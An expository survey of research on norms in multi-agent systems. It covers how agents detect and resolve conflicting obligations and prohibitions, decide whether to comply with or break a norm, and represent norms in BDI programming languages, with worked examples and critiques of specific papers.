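*Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues) defines a conflict as a situation in which fulfilling one norm violates another. In a direct conflict, one norm requires an act that another forbids, so the agent can find the conflict by comparing the two norms. In an indirect conflict, the norms require different acts that the agent cannot both perform, either because the acts exclude each other or because the only plans for performing them do.

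To find an indirect conflict, the agent needs knowledge that the norms do not contain. A duty to rescue people from an island conflicts with a ban on flying only if no boat can get there, so the agent must know the effects of its available actions. Duties to attend two meetings conflict only if the meetings overlap. Duties to pay two $50 bills conflict if the agent has $60 and no more money will arrive before the deadlines.

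Many researchers also treat a ban and a permission for the same act as a conflict. This conflict is milder because the agent can comply with the ban by not using the permission.

### Finding an overlap and removing it

Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, detect conflicts between norms that cover ranges of values. Suppose an agent has a duty to place sensors in areas 1 to 5 and is under a ban on placing them in areas 4 to 8:

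- O place(sensor, X) ∘ {1 ≤ X ≤ 5}
- F place(sensor, Y) ∘ {4 ≤ Y ≤ 8}

The procedure makes three checks:

1. **Do the norms concern the same agent, role and action?** The procedure uses unification, which looks for a way of filling in the variables that makes two expressions identical. Here it only has to replace Y with X.
2. **Do their ranges overlap?** It merges the constraints into {1 ≤ X ≤ 5, 4 ≤ X ≤ 8} and looks for a value that satisfies them all. Areas 4 and 5 do.
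3. **Are they in force at the same time?** If so, the norms conflict over areas 4 and 5.

The agent resolves the conflict by curtailing one norm, which means removing from its range whatever the other norm covers. It makes one copy of the curtailed norm for each constraint of the other norm and adds the opposite of that constraint to the copy. The duty has two constraints, 1 ≤ X and X ≤ 5. Curtailing the ban therefore produces a copy with X < 1, which the agent discards because it covers no area, and a copy with X > 5, which covers areas 6 to 8.

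| | Duty covers | Ban covers |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Areas 1 to 5 | Areas 4 to 8 |
| After curtailing the ban | Areas 1 to 5 | Areas 6 to 8 |
| After curtailing the duty | Areas 1 to 3 | Areas 4 to 8 |

The procedure treats the agent's identity and role as constraints too. If the ban applied to everyone and the duty to only one agent, the procedure would curtail the ban only for that agent. The system also keeps a history of its norms, so when it removes one, it can undo the curtailments that norm caused.

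Two norms can overlap without conflicting. The procedure treats a duty as covering every value in its range, but under Vasconcelos and colleagues' own test of compliance, one action within the range is enough, so the agent could comply with both norms by placing a sensor in area 2. Curtailing can even add to what the agent must do. If the duty covered areas 1 to 9 and the ban areas 4 to 6, curtailing would split the duty into one for areas 1 to 3 and another for areas 7 to 9, and the agent would have to place two sensors instead of one. Vasconcelos and colleagues say that their approach can be extended to obligations of this kind.

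The number of copies can also grow quickly. A new norm that conflicts with n existing norms, each with c constraints, can split into as many as cⁿ copies. For ten existing norms with three constraints each, the limit is 59,049 copies. Vasconcelos and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice and suggest setting an upper limit.

### A rescue in bad weather

For indirect conflicts, the designer supplies "domain axioms", which specify what an action involves. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' main example, the commander of team A must evacuate stranded aid workers. Team A is forbidden to fly helicopters in bad weather or to share intelligence from its drones. The weather then worsens.

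The duty to evacuate and the ban on flying apply to different actions, so comparing them directly reveals no conflict. But by an axiom, an evacuation involves gathering intelligence, flying a helicopter to the area and lifting the people out. The procedure extends the duty to each of these actions, so the commander now has a duty to fly, which directly conflicts with the ban.

One solution is to curtail the ban on flying for this commander and location. Another is to ask team B, whose helicopters the weather does not affect. Team B needs information about the location, so team A would have to curtail its ban on sharing intelligence to let this information go to one contact in team B. The procedure identifies the exception each option requires, but the commander still has to choose between the options.

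The axioms pass on bans the same way they pass on duties, which bans too much. A ban on evacuating an area would also ban gathering intelligence about it, even though someone might need that intelligence for another purpose.

### How NoA labels an agent's options

An agent may be able to avoid a conflict by fulfilling its duty in a different way. Kollingbaum and Norman (2003), in *NoA*, introduced an architecture in which obligations motivate an agent to act. Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues, in *Norm Refinement*, describe how a NoA agent checks its options. Each plan in its library lists the plan's effects. A plan is consistent with the agent's norms if it meets three conditions:

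- The plan itself is not a forbidden action.
- None of its effects is a forbidden state.
- None of its effects undoes a state that the agent is obliged to achieve.

The agent then labels each obligation according to how many of the plans that would fulfil it are consistent.

| Label | Consistent plans |
|---|---|
| Strongly consistent | All |
| Weakly consistent | At least one |
| Inconsistent | None |

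If one sensor is enough to fulfil the duty to place a sensor in areas 1 to 5, the duty is weakly consistent, because the ban does not cover areas 1 to 3. The agent can obey both norms without changing either. It also keeps its inconsistent plans on the list, with their labels, so it can still decide to break a norm.

In Kollingbaum and colleagues' example, a research laboratory has a contract to analyse a company's data. The contract forbids the laboratory to disclose the data or exceed its budget. One online service would do the analysis for free but requires users to publish their data, and another keeps the data private but costs more than the budget allows. If the agent's plans list publication and payment as effects, each plan breaks one ban, so the obligation to analyse the data is inconsistent with the bans.

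No two of these three norms conflict. The laboratory could pay for the private service if it had no budget limit, or use the free one if disclosure were not banned. Comparing pairs of norms would miss the conflict among all three, as with BOID's three-component conflicts, but NoA finds it because it tests every plan against all the current bans.

The label also shows what the laboratory and the company need to renegotiate. They can narrow a ban, add a permission that overrides it, or widen the obligation so that more plans fulfil it. But widening an obligation can defeat its purpose. In an example with toy blocks, an agent is both obliged and forbidden to move block *a*. Widening the obligation to cover any block lets the agent comply by moving another one, but block *a* stays where it is.

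### Which norm should win?

If renegotiation is impossible, the agent needs a reason to prefer one norm. Lawyers traditionally favor the norm from the higher authority (*lex superior*), the later norm (*lex posterior*) or the more specific norm (*lex specialis*). A designer can also rank the norms explicitly.

| Principle | Which norm wins | When it gives no good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Higher authority | The one from the more powerful issuer | The issuers have equal power |
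| Later date | The more recent one | The issuers are unrelated, so the order of their norms means little |
| Greater specificity | The one with the narrower scope | The scopes only partly overlap |
| Explicit priority | The one the designer ranked higher | The designer did not foresee the conflict |

Some systems restrict or combine these principles. Santos and colleagues describe OWL-POLAR, a policy language that prefers the later norm only if the same authority issued both. NoA gives precedence to the more specific norm if one norm's scope lies inside the other's, and to the more recent norm if the scopes only partly overlap. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' procedure, the designer writes policies that determine which norm to curtail. If no policy applies, the procedure curtails the newer norm rather than the older one.

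Choosing the more specific norm and choosing the newer one can lead to different results. Criado, Black and Luck, in *A Coherence Maximisation Process For Solving Normative Inconsistencies*, describe a program that assigns a university's web pages to a fast server or a slow one. One norm forbids use of the fast server, which the university reserves for important pages. Another permits academics to use it when the slow server is overloaded. Suppose the university issued the permission in March and the ban in June. If the more specific norm prevails, the permission is an exception to the ban and academics may still use the fast server when the slow one is overloaded, but if the newer norm prevails, the ban has replaced the permission. The right answer depends on whether the university meant to abolish the exception in June, which the program can't determine from the norms' dates or scopes.

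An explicit ranking avoids this uncertainty but may be too coarse. Santos and colleagues describe a logic that ranks an agent's roles. In one example, an officer orders a Christian soldier to kill an enemy. If the role of soldier ranks higher, the order overrides the Christian duty not to kill. But every other norm for soldiers then also overrides every conflicting norm for Christians, even when the military rule is trivial.

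### Choosing the most coherent set

All these principles compare two norms at a time, but an agent may face several connected conflicts. Suppose the web program must also use whichever server is not under maintenance, and must not use any server during a security threat. If the slow server is overloaded and under maintenance, the page belongs to an academic, and the system detects an attack, then one norm requires the program to use the fast server, one permits it, and two prohibit it.

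Criado and colleagues resolve conflicts between norms using a theory of coherence from the philosopher Paul Thagard. The agent builds a graph that links its norms with its relevant beliefs and desires. Items that support each other have a positive link, and items that clash have a negative one. The agent then divides the items into an accepted set and a rejected set. A positive link counts towards coherence if both its ends are in the same set, and a negative link counts if they are in different sets. The best division has the highest total weight of links that count. An agent could instead work down a ranked list and keep each norm that is compatible with those it has already kept, but this would give no weight to the way that lower-ranked norms support one another.

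In the server example, the duty and the permission support each other, and so do the two bans, but each norm in one pair conflicts with both norms in the other. The agent can therefore satisfy every link between the four norms by accepting one pair and rejecting the other. Which pair it accepts depends on the rest of the graph, including how certain the agent is that an attack is under way. The same norms can lead to different outcomes in different circumstances, without a designer foreseeing each case.

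*Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, by Criado, Argente and colleagues, gives formulas for the conflicts in an earlier version of this agent. Each norm instance has a degree between 0 and 1. The link between an obligation and a ban on the same thing has a value of minus the smaller degree, so degrees of 0.8 and 0.6 give −0.6. For a ban and a permission, the value is 1 minus the sum of the degrees, so the same degrees give a weaker link of −0.4.

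The degrees depend on how sure the agent is that a norm is active and how convenient it is to comply. With equal weights, an "egoist" agent that is certain a duty is active gives the duty a degree of 1 if it wants the result and 0.5 if it does not. The agent's own desires therefore influence which norm survives a conflict. That may be acceptable in an agent that represents one owner, but it makes coherence a poor substitute for a neutral rule of precedence. Criado and colleagues leave setting the weights to future work and have not evaluated this version.

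### Checking a policy before use

A designer can remove some conflicts before the agent runs. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, use the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which Gelfond and Lobo introduced in 2008. AOPL has strict rules, defeasible rules that begin with "normally", and statements of preference between defeasible rules. The norms about the fast server could look like this:

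- d1: **normally** ¬permitted(use_fast)
- d2: **normally** permitted(use_fast) **if** academic_page, slow_overloaded
- prefer(d2, d1)

A translator turns the policy into answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver finds the sets of facts, called answer sets, that satisfy all the rules. A policy is *consistent* if it has at least one answer set in every possible state of the world, and *categorical*, or unambiguous, if it has exactly one.

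The three lines above are unambiguous. Without the preference, the policy has two answer sets whenever an academic's page arrives and the slow server is overloaded, one that permits use of the fast server and one that does not. The policy is still consistent, so the designer needs the second test to find the ambiguity. If d1 and d2 were strict rules, they would contradict each other in that state and the policy would have no answer set. Tummala and Inclezan think ambiguity is usually a flaw in the policy's design, and their planner, which also weighs penalties, assumes that the designer has removed it.

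A policy can pass both tests and still require an action that it does not permit. Researchers call this a modality conflict. Suppose one strict rule obliges a self-driving car to stop for pedestrians and another does not permit it to stop on a railway crossing. When pedestrians are on the crossing, the policy yields both obl(stop) and ¬permitted(stop). AOPL treats obligation and permission as separate, so these two conclusions do not formally contradict each other.

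Tummala and Inclezan mention that a designer can add rules making "not permitted to stop" equivalent to "obliged not to stop". These rules alone would not reveal the problem, because obl(stop) and obl(¬stop) do not contradict each other in AOPL either. The designer would also need a rule that every obligatory action is permitted. The policy would then yield both permitted(stop) and ¬permitted(stop), so it would correctly fail the consistency test.

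### Conflicts that remain undetected

Santos and colleagues found that every method they surveyed for finding indirect conflicts relies on the designer to write down how actions, roles and other parts of the domain are related. If nobody records that an evacuation involves flying, the commander's conflict goes undetected until someone tries to carry out the rescue.

An error in writing a norm can hide a conflict too. In the server example, the security norm should forbid using either server, but the formula Criado, Black and Luck print for it forbids only using both at once. A program checking that formula would find no conflict with the duty to use the fast server.

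Santos and colleagues also report that all the detection methods they surveyed compare norms in pairs. NoA's labels partly overcome this limit, as the laboratory example shows, but NoA still labels one obligation at a time. Suppose an agent has $100 and owes three bills of $50. It can pay any two, so no pair of duties conflicts. Each payment is consistent by NoA's test, because paying one bill neither breaks a ban nor cancels another payment. An agent that builds complete extensions, as BOID does, could find this conflict if its beliefs include a rule about what it can afford.

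## How does an agent decide whether to break a norm?

Even when no two norms conflict, an agent may not want to comply. The passenger may prefer not to pay for a ticket. The most direct way to decide is to weigh what the agent would lose by complying against what it would probably lose by breaking the norm.

### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a ticket costs 3, the fine for riding without one is 60, and inspectors check 4% of trips. Riding free then costs an average of 0.04 × 60 = 2.4 per trip. This is less than the ticket, so the passenger breaks the norm. In general, if c is the cost of complying, F the sanction and p the chance of detection, the agent violates the norm when:

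p × F < c

The break-even chance of detection is c/F, here 3/60 or 5%. The operator could make the passenger buy a ticket by checking more than 5% of trips or by raising the fine above 75. If offenders must buy a ticket as well as pay the fine, the break-even chance falls to 3/63, or about 4.8%.

In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) describe an agent, designed by Fagundes and colleagues, that decides whether to break a norm by comparing the expected utility of conforming with that of violating. The agent considers both how much it would lose by violating the norm and the chance that someone would detect the violation.

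The rule needs only three numbers, and it leaves out a good deal:

- **What the agent would lose.** A fine of 60 may be trivial for one agent and leave another unable to pay its rent. The average also hides the fact that the passenger pays either nothing or 60.
- **Other consequences for the agent**, such as a reward for complying, a bad reputation or shame.
- **Harm to others.** The operator's lost fare does not count.
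- **The source of p.** Inspectors decide whom to check and may let an offender off.
- **The purpose of the norm.** The rule treats fare-dodging and blocking an ambulance alike if the expected fines and the savings are the same.

The rule also treats each trip separately, although a regular passenger decides repeatedly and can learn how often inspectors come. And it measures everything in the same unit, which the programming language N-2APL avoids by only ranking norms and goals.

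### Nine strategies for complying

Lopez y Lopez measures sanctions by their effect on the agent's goals rather than in money, so a punishment matters only if it hinders a goal and a reward only if it helps one. For example, promising a child spinach pie for tidying his room gives him no incentive if he dislikes spinach. The thesis defines nine strategies for deciding whether to comply with a norm, which need different amounts of information.

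| Strategy | When the agent complies | What it has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Always | Only the norm |
| Rebellious | Never | Only the norm |
| Fearful | The norm carries any punishment | Whether there is a punishment |
| Greedy | The norm carries any reward | Whether there is a reward |
| Pressured | The punishment would hinder more important goals than compliance would | Its goals, their importance and the punishment |
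| Opportunistic | The reward would help more important goals than compliance would hinder | Its goals, their importance and the reward |
| Simple imitation | Another agent has complied | What others did |
| Reasoned imitation | Others gained a reward by complying or suffered a punishment for violating | What others did and what followed |
| Reciprocation | Those who benefit from the norm have complied with norms that benefited the agent | Who has helped it before |

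Suppose a pressured passenger wants a coffee today and a restaurant dinner on Friday. If it buys the ticket, it can't afford the coffee, and if it has to pay the fine, it can't afford the dinner. If the dinner matters more to it, the passenger buys the ticket, even if inspectors check only 4% of trips, because in the model every violation is punished.

The thesis also combines strategies. A "selfish" agent is both pressured and opportunistic, and complies if either a threat or a reward gives it reason to. However, the printed formula joins the two conditions with "and", so a norm with a fine but no reward, such as the ticket norm, could never meet the agent's test for compliance. Replacing "and" with "or" fixes this, but the agent still weighs the threat and the reward separately against the goals that compliance hinders. If compliance hinders goals worth 5, while the punishment threatens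 goals worth 3 and the reward helps other goals worth 3, the agent refuses, although complying would leave it better off by 1.

Reasoned imitation allows for imperfect enforcement, but a single observation is enough for an agent to decide whether to comply. Seeing a fare-dodger pay a fine gives a passenger a reason to comply, and seeing one go free gives it a reason to violate the norm. If the passenger has seen both, it has no clear answer.

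Once the agent has decided, it has to bring its goals into line. López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, in *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies*, give this update:

goals′ = (goals ∪ N) \ (H ∪ R ∪ P)

N contains the goals that the accepted norms require, and H contains the existing goals that those would hinder. R contains the goals that the rewards will achieve without further effort, and P contains the goals that the punishments for rejected norms will hinder. A passenger therefore gives up its Friday dinner as soon as it decides to ride free, before any inspector appears, because the fine would hinder that goal. This makes sense if the fine is certain, but not if the chance of a fine is 4%.

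Lopez y Lopez simulated societies of social, rebellious and selfish agents, and a fourth type that obeys harmless norms and weighs the rest selfishly. When all agents were the same type, rebels achieved the smallest share of their goals because nobody did anything for anyone else. In mixed societies, rebels did better than their neighbours because they benefited from the norms that others kept, even though the simulation punished every violation. But the simulation selected punishments at random, so the result does not show that rebellion would be worthwhile under sanctions designed to deter it.

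### Predicting what the enforcer will do

A fine requires somebody to impose it. López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, in *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, represent this as a second norm. When an agent violates the first norm, the second becomes active and obliges certain agents, the "defenders", to punish the offender. An inspector is therefore an agent with a duty that it may fail to perform.

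In a 2001 design by Boella and Lesmo, as Lopez y Lopez summarises it, the agent complies with a norm if it believes that the norm's defender intends to punish it, and otherwise violates the norm. Lopez y Lopez objects that a defender cannot intend to punish an agent before knowing how it will behave. But a defender can intend in advance to punish any violation. For example, an inspector can board a train intending to fine anyone without a ticket, and a passenger can predict this.

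An agent that models the enforcer can reach a different decision even when the average risk stays the same. Suppose inspectors travel on 10% of trains and fine 40% of the fare-dodgers on board. The overall chance of a fine is 4%, so a passenger that knows only the average doesn't buy a ticket. If it sees an inspector on the platform, the chance rises to 40% and the expected fine to 24, so it buys one. If it knows no inspector is on the train, the expected fine is zero.

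The rules an enforcer must follow can matter as much as its habits. In an example from Yan and colleagues, an agent called Alice misses a deadline. Unless she is in an emergency, the system orders a fine, and another agent, Bob, has two seconds to apply it or face removal from the system. If Alice knows these rules, she can predict that an emergency will excuse her and that otherwise Bob will have a strong reason to fine her.

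### Shame and reproach

Other people's reactions can also deter a violation. Argente, Del Val and colleagues, in *Normative Emotional Agents*, use the example of taxi drivers who wait in line for customers. A driver who goes straight to the front earns more but angers the other drivers and may feel ashamed. A driver who cares only about his own income may feel satisfied instead.

Several designs build such reactions into the agent. In one by Ferreira and colleagues, an agent feels pride or shame at its own acts, and admiration or reproach at those of others. The emotion's strength depends partly on how acceptable and unexpected the act was. In another, by Ahmad and colleagues, an agent that fails to perform a duty on time feels shame, which makes it reconsider its plans.

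Unlike a fine, shame doesn't depend on detection. If riding free causes shame that the passenger would pay s to avoid, the violation costs p × F + s. In the ticket example this is 2.4 + s, so the passenger buys a ticket if s is more than 0.6. A little shame can therefore make up for weak enforcement, but the designer has to decide how much shame the agent feels.

In one test by Argente and colleagues, agents competed for scarce food under a norm against attacking any agent eating its own food. Agents with both the norm and emotions ended up stronger and attacked less often than agents with the norm alone.

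### The least total weight of violations

Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic, published in October 2026, minimises the total weight of violated norms and ignores the agent's own interests. A passenger using this logic buys a ticket if it can, whatever the price, because buying one violates no norm. It breaks a norm only if it cannot keep them all, unless the designer adds the agent's wishes as norms.

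The logic is "doxastic", meaning that it represents beliefs, and an agent acting on its beliefs can decide differently than it would if it knew the facts. In the main example, an emergency vehicle approaches a self-driving car from behind. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right to let the vehicle pass. Another, with weight 2, forbids moving right if a cyclist is there. The car knows about the emergency vehicle but not whether there is a cyclist.

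| Decision | Weight if there is no cyclist | Weight if there is a cyclist | Weight judged by the car's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If there is no cyclist, moving right would be the better choice, but the car does not move. The logic evaluates each decision by its worst case across all the situations that the car's beliefs allow. Engesser and Ciabattoni consider it unrealistic to assume the best case, and they reject taking an average because the situations may not be equally likely.

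An agent that knew the probabilities could use the expected-cost rule instead. If the chance of a cyclist is q, moving right has an expected weight of 2q, so the car would move right whenever q is below 50%. Few people would accept a 49% risk of driving into a cyclist. A weight of 2 is enough under the worst-case rule but far too low under the expected-cost rule, so the same weights cannot be used for both. To stop the car from moving right at a 1% risk, the weight would have to be more than 100.

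Engesser and Ciabattoni also show how to write the norms so that judging compliance by the agent's beliefs gives the same result as judging it by the facts. The car must move right if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it cannot rule one out. A car that is unsure about the cyclist now complies fully by not moving right, whether or not a cyclist is there. They prove that the two ways of judging agree if all the norms depend on the agent's own beliefs in this way and those beliefs are true.

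This agreement can hide harm. Suppose the car wrongly concludes that no cyclist is there. The rewritten norms then require it to move right, and it can hit the cyclist without violating either of them, though it would violate the original norms. An agent can use norms about beliefs to decide what it can reasonably do with its information, but a designer still needs norms about facts to identify the harm. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented or tested their method.

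### Is a sanction just a price?

A passenger who rides free because the expected fine of 2.4 is less than the fare of 3 treats the fine as the price of a service. According to the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority, this misses the point of a rule. An authoritative rule is a reason to do what it requires and also a reason not to act on certain other reasons, which Raz calls an "exclusionary" reason. If the ticket rule has authority over the passenger, it excludes the wish to save 3 as a reason for riding free, so halving the fine would make no difference to what the passenger should do.

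Treating sanctions as prices can also lead people to break a norm more often. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres where some parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine, and the number of late parents there roughly doubled. It stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt an obligation to the staff but now felt they were paying for extra time.

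The study is about people. Its finding matters mainly for agents that also have something like shame or respect for norms, which a fine could weaken. An agent that complies only to avoid fines has no such motives.

The objection also applies to some norms more than others. A library may not mind whether a reader returns a book on time or pays for another week, so an agent that weighs the fine against the trouble of returning the book does what the library wants. But a city that fines drivers for blocking ambulances wants them to keep the way clear, even if they would rather pay the fine.

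In Raz's theory, a rule excludes only some reasons, so an agent may still break it for others. A ban on crossing at a red light, for example, may exclude being in a hurry as a reason to cross, but not escaping from a fire. An agent built on this idea needs to know which reasons a rule excludes and how strong the others are.

One reply to the objection is to build agents that internalise norms and follow them for their own sake. In the original version of the food simulation, agents that respected each other's food attacked far less than agents that only avoided attacking anyone stronger. But both kinds followed a fixed rule, so the simulation does not show how an agent should recognise a justified exception. If a designer represents respect for a norm as a bonus for complying, the agent still weighs that bonus against what it would gain by breaking the norm, and a large enough gain will outweigh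 it.

Another reply is to set hard limits. Engesser and Ciabattoni's method lets the designer restrict which decisions are possible. A solver must respect these restrictions, whereas it may break an ordinary norm and incur a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The agent therefore cannot make a forbidden decision, however large the benefit. Hard limits have the same weakness as regimentation, because the agent cannot make an exception that its designer did not foresee. If the limits contradict one another, the agent cannot make any decision.

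### PAVE's separate test of legitimacy

An agent can also decide whether a violation would be justified before considering whether it would be advantageous. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with agents driven by large language models. The architecture is named after its four modules: perception, assessment, verdict and emulation, which carries out the decision.

The assessment module has the language model give five separate scores from 1 to 100. They cover the risk of a sanction, how far others are complying, how far others expect compliance, the benefit of a violation, and its legitimacy. The legitimacy score depends on three criteria:

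- **Necessity.** Would complying cause real harm?
- **Proportionality.** Is the violation the smallest that will do?
- **Absence of alternatives.** Is there no lawful way to achieve the same result?

Each agent has a threshold for legitimacy and may weigh the other scores only if the legitimacy score is above it. Otherwise, the agent must comply, however large the benefit of breaking the norm. The passenger who wants to save 3 would fail the test of necessity because paying does no real harm, so the inspection rate would not matter.

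Yehia and colleagues tested the design in a simulated town with traffic rules. In one scenario, a fire breaks out in a café and the quickest way to safety is across a red light. Another adds traffic officers who tell people to hold back. In the last, commuters who are fifteen minutes late see other pedestrians cross against the signal. With GPT-4o as the language model, no agent broke a rule before the fire. During the fire, the agents from the café broke rules at 81% of their opportunities. They returned to normal soon after leaving the danger area.

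The researchers also ran the scenarios without the legitimacy threshold, and with ordinary agents that had none of PAVE's modules.

| Behaviour (GPT-4o) | PAVE | PAVE without the threshold | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late commuters who copy jaywalkers | 4% | 39% | 58% |
| Breaking unrelated rules during the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Obeying traffic officers during the fire | 94% | 78% | 16% |

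The comparison with the middle column is more informative because only the threshold was removed there. Without it, the agents were far more likely to break rules for convenience. The ordinary agents also had a separate fault, since they rated the fire as barely more important than a traffic light and often carried on with their day.

The threshold works less well with a weaker model. With GPT-4o-mini, 10% of late commuters copied the jaywalkers, and agents obeyed officers 71% of the time. One reason may be that the threshold is an instruction in the model's prompt, so it depends on the model following it. A designer could instead have ordinary code compare the two numbers, so that the limit always applied. All four models in the study are much less capable than those available in late 2026.

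The scenarios are a weak test of judgment because the prompt for scoring legitimacy contains much of the answer. It includes example scores of 92 for a nearby fire and 12 for time pressure, along with a statement that being short of time does not make a violation necessary. The experiment shows that the models can apply these examples consistently, but not that they can judge an unfamiliar case. Yehia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test disputed emergencies or conflicting authorities. They also asked thirty people to rate how plausible the agents' reasoning and behaviour were, but not whether the violations were right. PAVE averaged 5.78 out of 7 and the ordinary agents 3.42.

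The threshold also varies with the agent's personality. A fashion designer who trusts her own judgment has a threshold of 40, and a cautious pharmacist has one of 70. If both give a violation a score of 50, only the designer may commit it. This variety suits a simulation of human behaviour, but a deployed system would do better with a threshold that depends on how serious the rule is.

Above the threshold, PAVE goes back to weighing downsides. The agents in the fire usually obeyed the officers even when their legitimacy scores would have allowed them to leave. Yehia and colleagues count this as proper respect for authority. But PAVE doesn't score whether an officer's order is sound, and an officer's presence raises the score for the risk of a sanction. So an agent with a good reason to escape may stay near a fire because it expects a sanction for leaving.

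## How are norms built into agent programming languages?

An agent can weigh a norm only if its program can represent it. The usual BDI languages provide beliefs, goals and plans but no norms. Programmers can work around this by writing a plan for each norm they expect and ranking these plans above the agent's others. Lee, Padget and colleagues (2014) object in *N-Jason* that such an agent has no plan for a norm its programmer did not expect, and that it cannot choose to break a norm if the plans for norms always come first.

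The widely cited platform JaCaMo connects Jason, a popular BDI language, to a tool for modelling organisations and another for programming the agents' environment. When an agent acquires an obligation, JaCaMo notifies it with an event. Alechina and colleagues point out that the agents have no explicit mechanism for reasoning about the norm, its deadline or its sanction. JaCaMo could notify the passenger that it must have a ticket, but the passenger's response depends on the plan its programmer wrote for that event.

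### Adding goals and suppressing plans

In 2009 Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck extended AgentSpeak(L), the language on which Jason is based, to give agents a general way to respond to norms. When an obligation comes into force, the agent adds a plan for fulfilling it. When a prohibition comes into force, the agent suppresses every plan in its library that would violate it.

According to Meneguzzi and colleagues' paper on ν-BDI, an agent in this design can ignore a norm when it first perceives it, but after accepting the norm it cannot decide that a particular violation would be worthwhile. The suppression is also coarse, because a norm can refer only to a very specific instance of a plan or to all its instances. To forbid evacuations into areas 4 to 8, a programmer would have to list every forbidden instance or suppress the evacuation plan altogether.

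Neto, da Silva and de Lucena add in *NBDI* that this kind of suppression ignores priorities. A minor ban can remove the plan an agent needs for its most important goal.

### Scoring each norm

NBDI (norm, belief, desire, intention) lets the agent choose. Neto and colleagues implemented it in Normative Jason, an extension of Jason. For each active norm, the agent calculates two scores:

- **Fulfilment.** The agent adds points if an obligation requires something it already wants, and subtracts points if a prohibition blocks something it wants. It then adds points for every desire that the reward would serve.
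- **Violation.** The agent scores the effect of the punishment on its desires.

Each element of a norm counts for one point. The agent plans to fulfil the norm if the first score is at least as high as the second. The main example is a rescue team that wants to evacuate stranded aid workers in bad weather.

| Norm | Rewards | Punishments | Fulfil | Violate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate the workers | 2 | 1 | +3 | −1 |
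| Do not evacuate in bad weather | 0 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Do not use helicopters in bad weather | 2 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

Each of the three norms is worth fulfilling on its own, but the first two contradict each other, so the agent compares its two options. Evacuating gives 3 − 2 = 1 and staying put gives −1 − 1 = −2, so the agent evacuates and breaks the second norm. It also checks that it has not chosen to violate both an obligation and a prohibition concerning the same state, which would be impossible.

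The agent then raises the priority of desires and plans that fit the norms it has decided to fulfil, and lowers the priority of those that conflict with them. A plan that uses helicopters loses a point but stays in the library, so the agent will still choose it if it was far enough ahead of the alternatives.

The violation scores in the table do not follow from Neto and colleagues' printed algorithm. The punishments are obligations to hand back troops or helicopters. The algorithm counts such an obligation only if it matches something the agent wants, and then counts it as a benefit. All three violation scores should therefore be zero, and the agent would decide to break the second norm without detecting a conflict. The outcome is the same here, but the error would matter for a passenger. A fine is an obligation to pay, so an agent that followed the printed algorithm would treat fines as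 harmless. NBDI also does not represent the chance of detection and assumes that punishment is certain.

### Ranking the ways to carry out a plan

ν-BDI, whose norm instances an earlier section described, judges each way of filling in a plan's variables separately. In an early version, Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Nu-BDI*, have the agent annotate its plans. The agent goes through every step of every plan, finds the active norms that apply to the step, and attaches their constraints to it. If a norm bans evacuations into areas 4 to 8, the evacuation step acquires the condition that its destination lies outside that range. The agent can then reject an evacuation to area 5 and keep the same plan for area 3. Because it collects the conditions for the whole plan, it can discover a violation before it starts rather than halfway through.

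The computation needed for annotation grows with the number of plans, the length of the longest plan and the number of active norms. With 50 plans of up to ten steps each and 20 norms, the agent makes at most 10,000 checks.

The printed rule for prohibitions contains a mistake. It negates each of the ban's constraints and requires all the negations to hold, when only one should have to. Under a ban on evacuating to areas 4 to 8, a destination would have to be both below 4 and above 8, so no evacuation would comply.

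The 2015 version replaces annotation with simulation. The agent runs through each possible way of carrying out a plan, counts the norms it would fulfil (f) and violate (v), and calculates:

utility = base utility + f × w₁ − v × w₂

The base utility is the plan's value apart from the norms, w₁ is the weight for a fulfilment, and w₂ is the weight for a violation. In the flood example, there are six ways to evacuate area 1 and send emergency services to it. With a base utility of 0 and both weights at 1, the results are as follows.

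| Evacuate people to | Send services from | Ban on unsafe areas | Duty to send services from nearby | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

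The agent chooses the fourth option. It would break the ban if evacuating to area 2 had a high enough base utility. For example, a base utility of 3 for the first option would outweigh the 2 points for full compliance. A designer who wants an obedient agent can set the base utilities and w₁ to zero and discard any option with a negative total.

Every norm has the same weight in this formula, so sending help from one area too far away counts as much as moving people into an unsafe area. Meneguzzi and colleagues present this as a simplification, and separate weights would be easy to add. Ranking only the plans the agent already has for the current event is a harder limit. If none of those plans fulfils an active duty, ν-BDI does not create a goal to fulfil it.

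Meneguzzi and colleagues say that their tests and analysis show that the amount of computation stays within reasonable bounds, but they give no running times and leave a detailed analysis to future work. The number of simulations could become a problem. The plan in the example requires two different safe areas in numerical order, which gives six options with five areas and would give 1,176 with 50.

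### Scheduling duties with N-2APL

Alechina and colleagues based N-2APL on 2APL, another BDI language, and designed it for agents that may not have time for all their duties. The programmer specifies how long each plan takes and ranks all goals and sanctions together. When an organisation sends the agent an obligation, the agent adopts it as a goal with a deadline. The goal's priority depends on how important it is to avoid the sanction, because the agent has no other interest in fulfilling the obligation.

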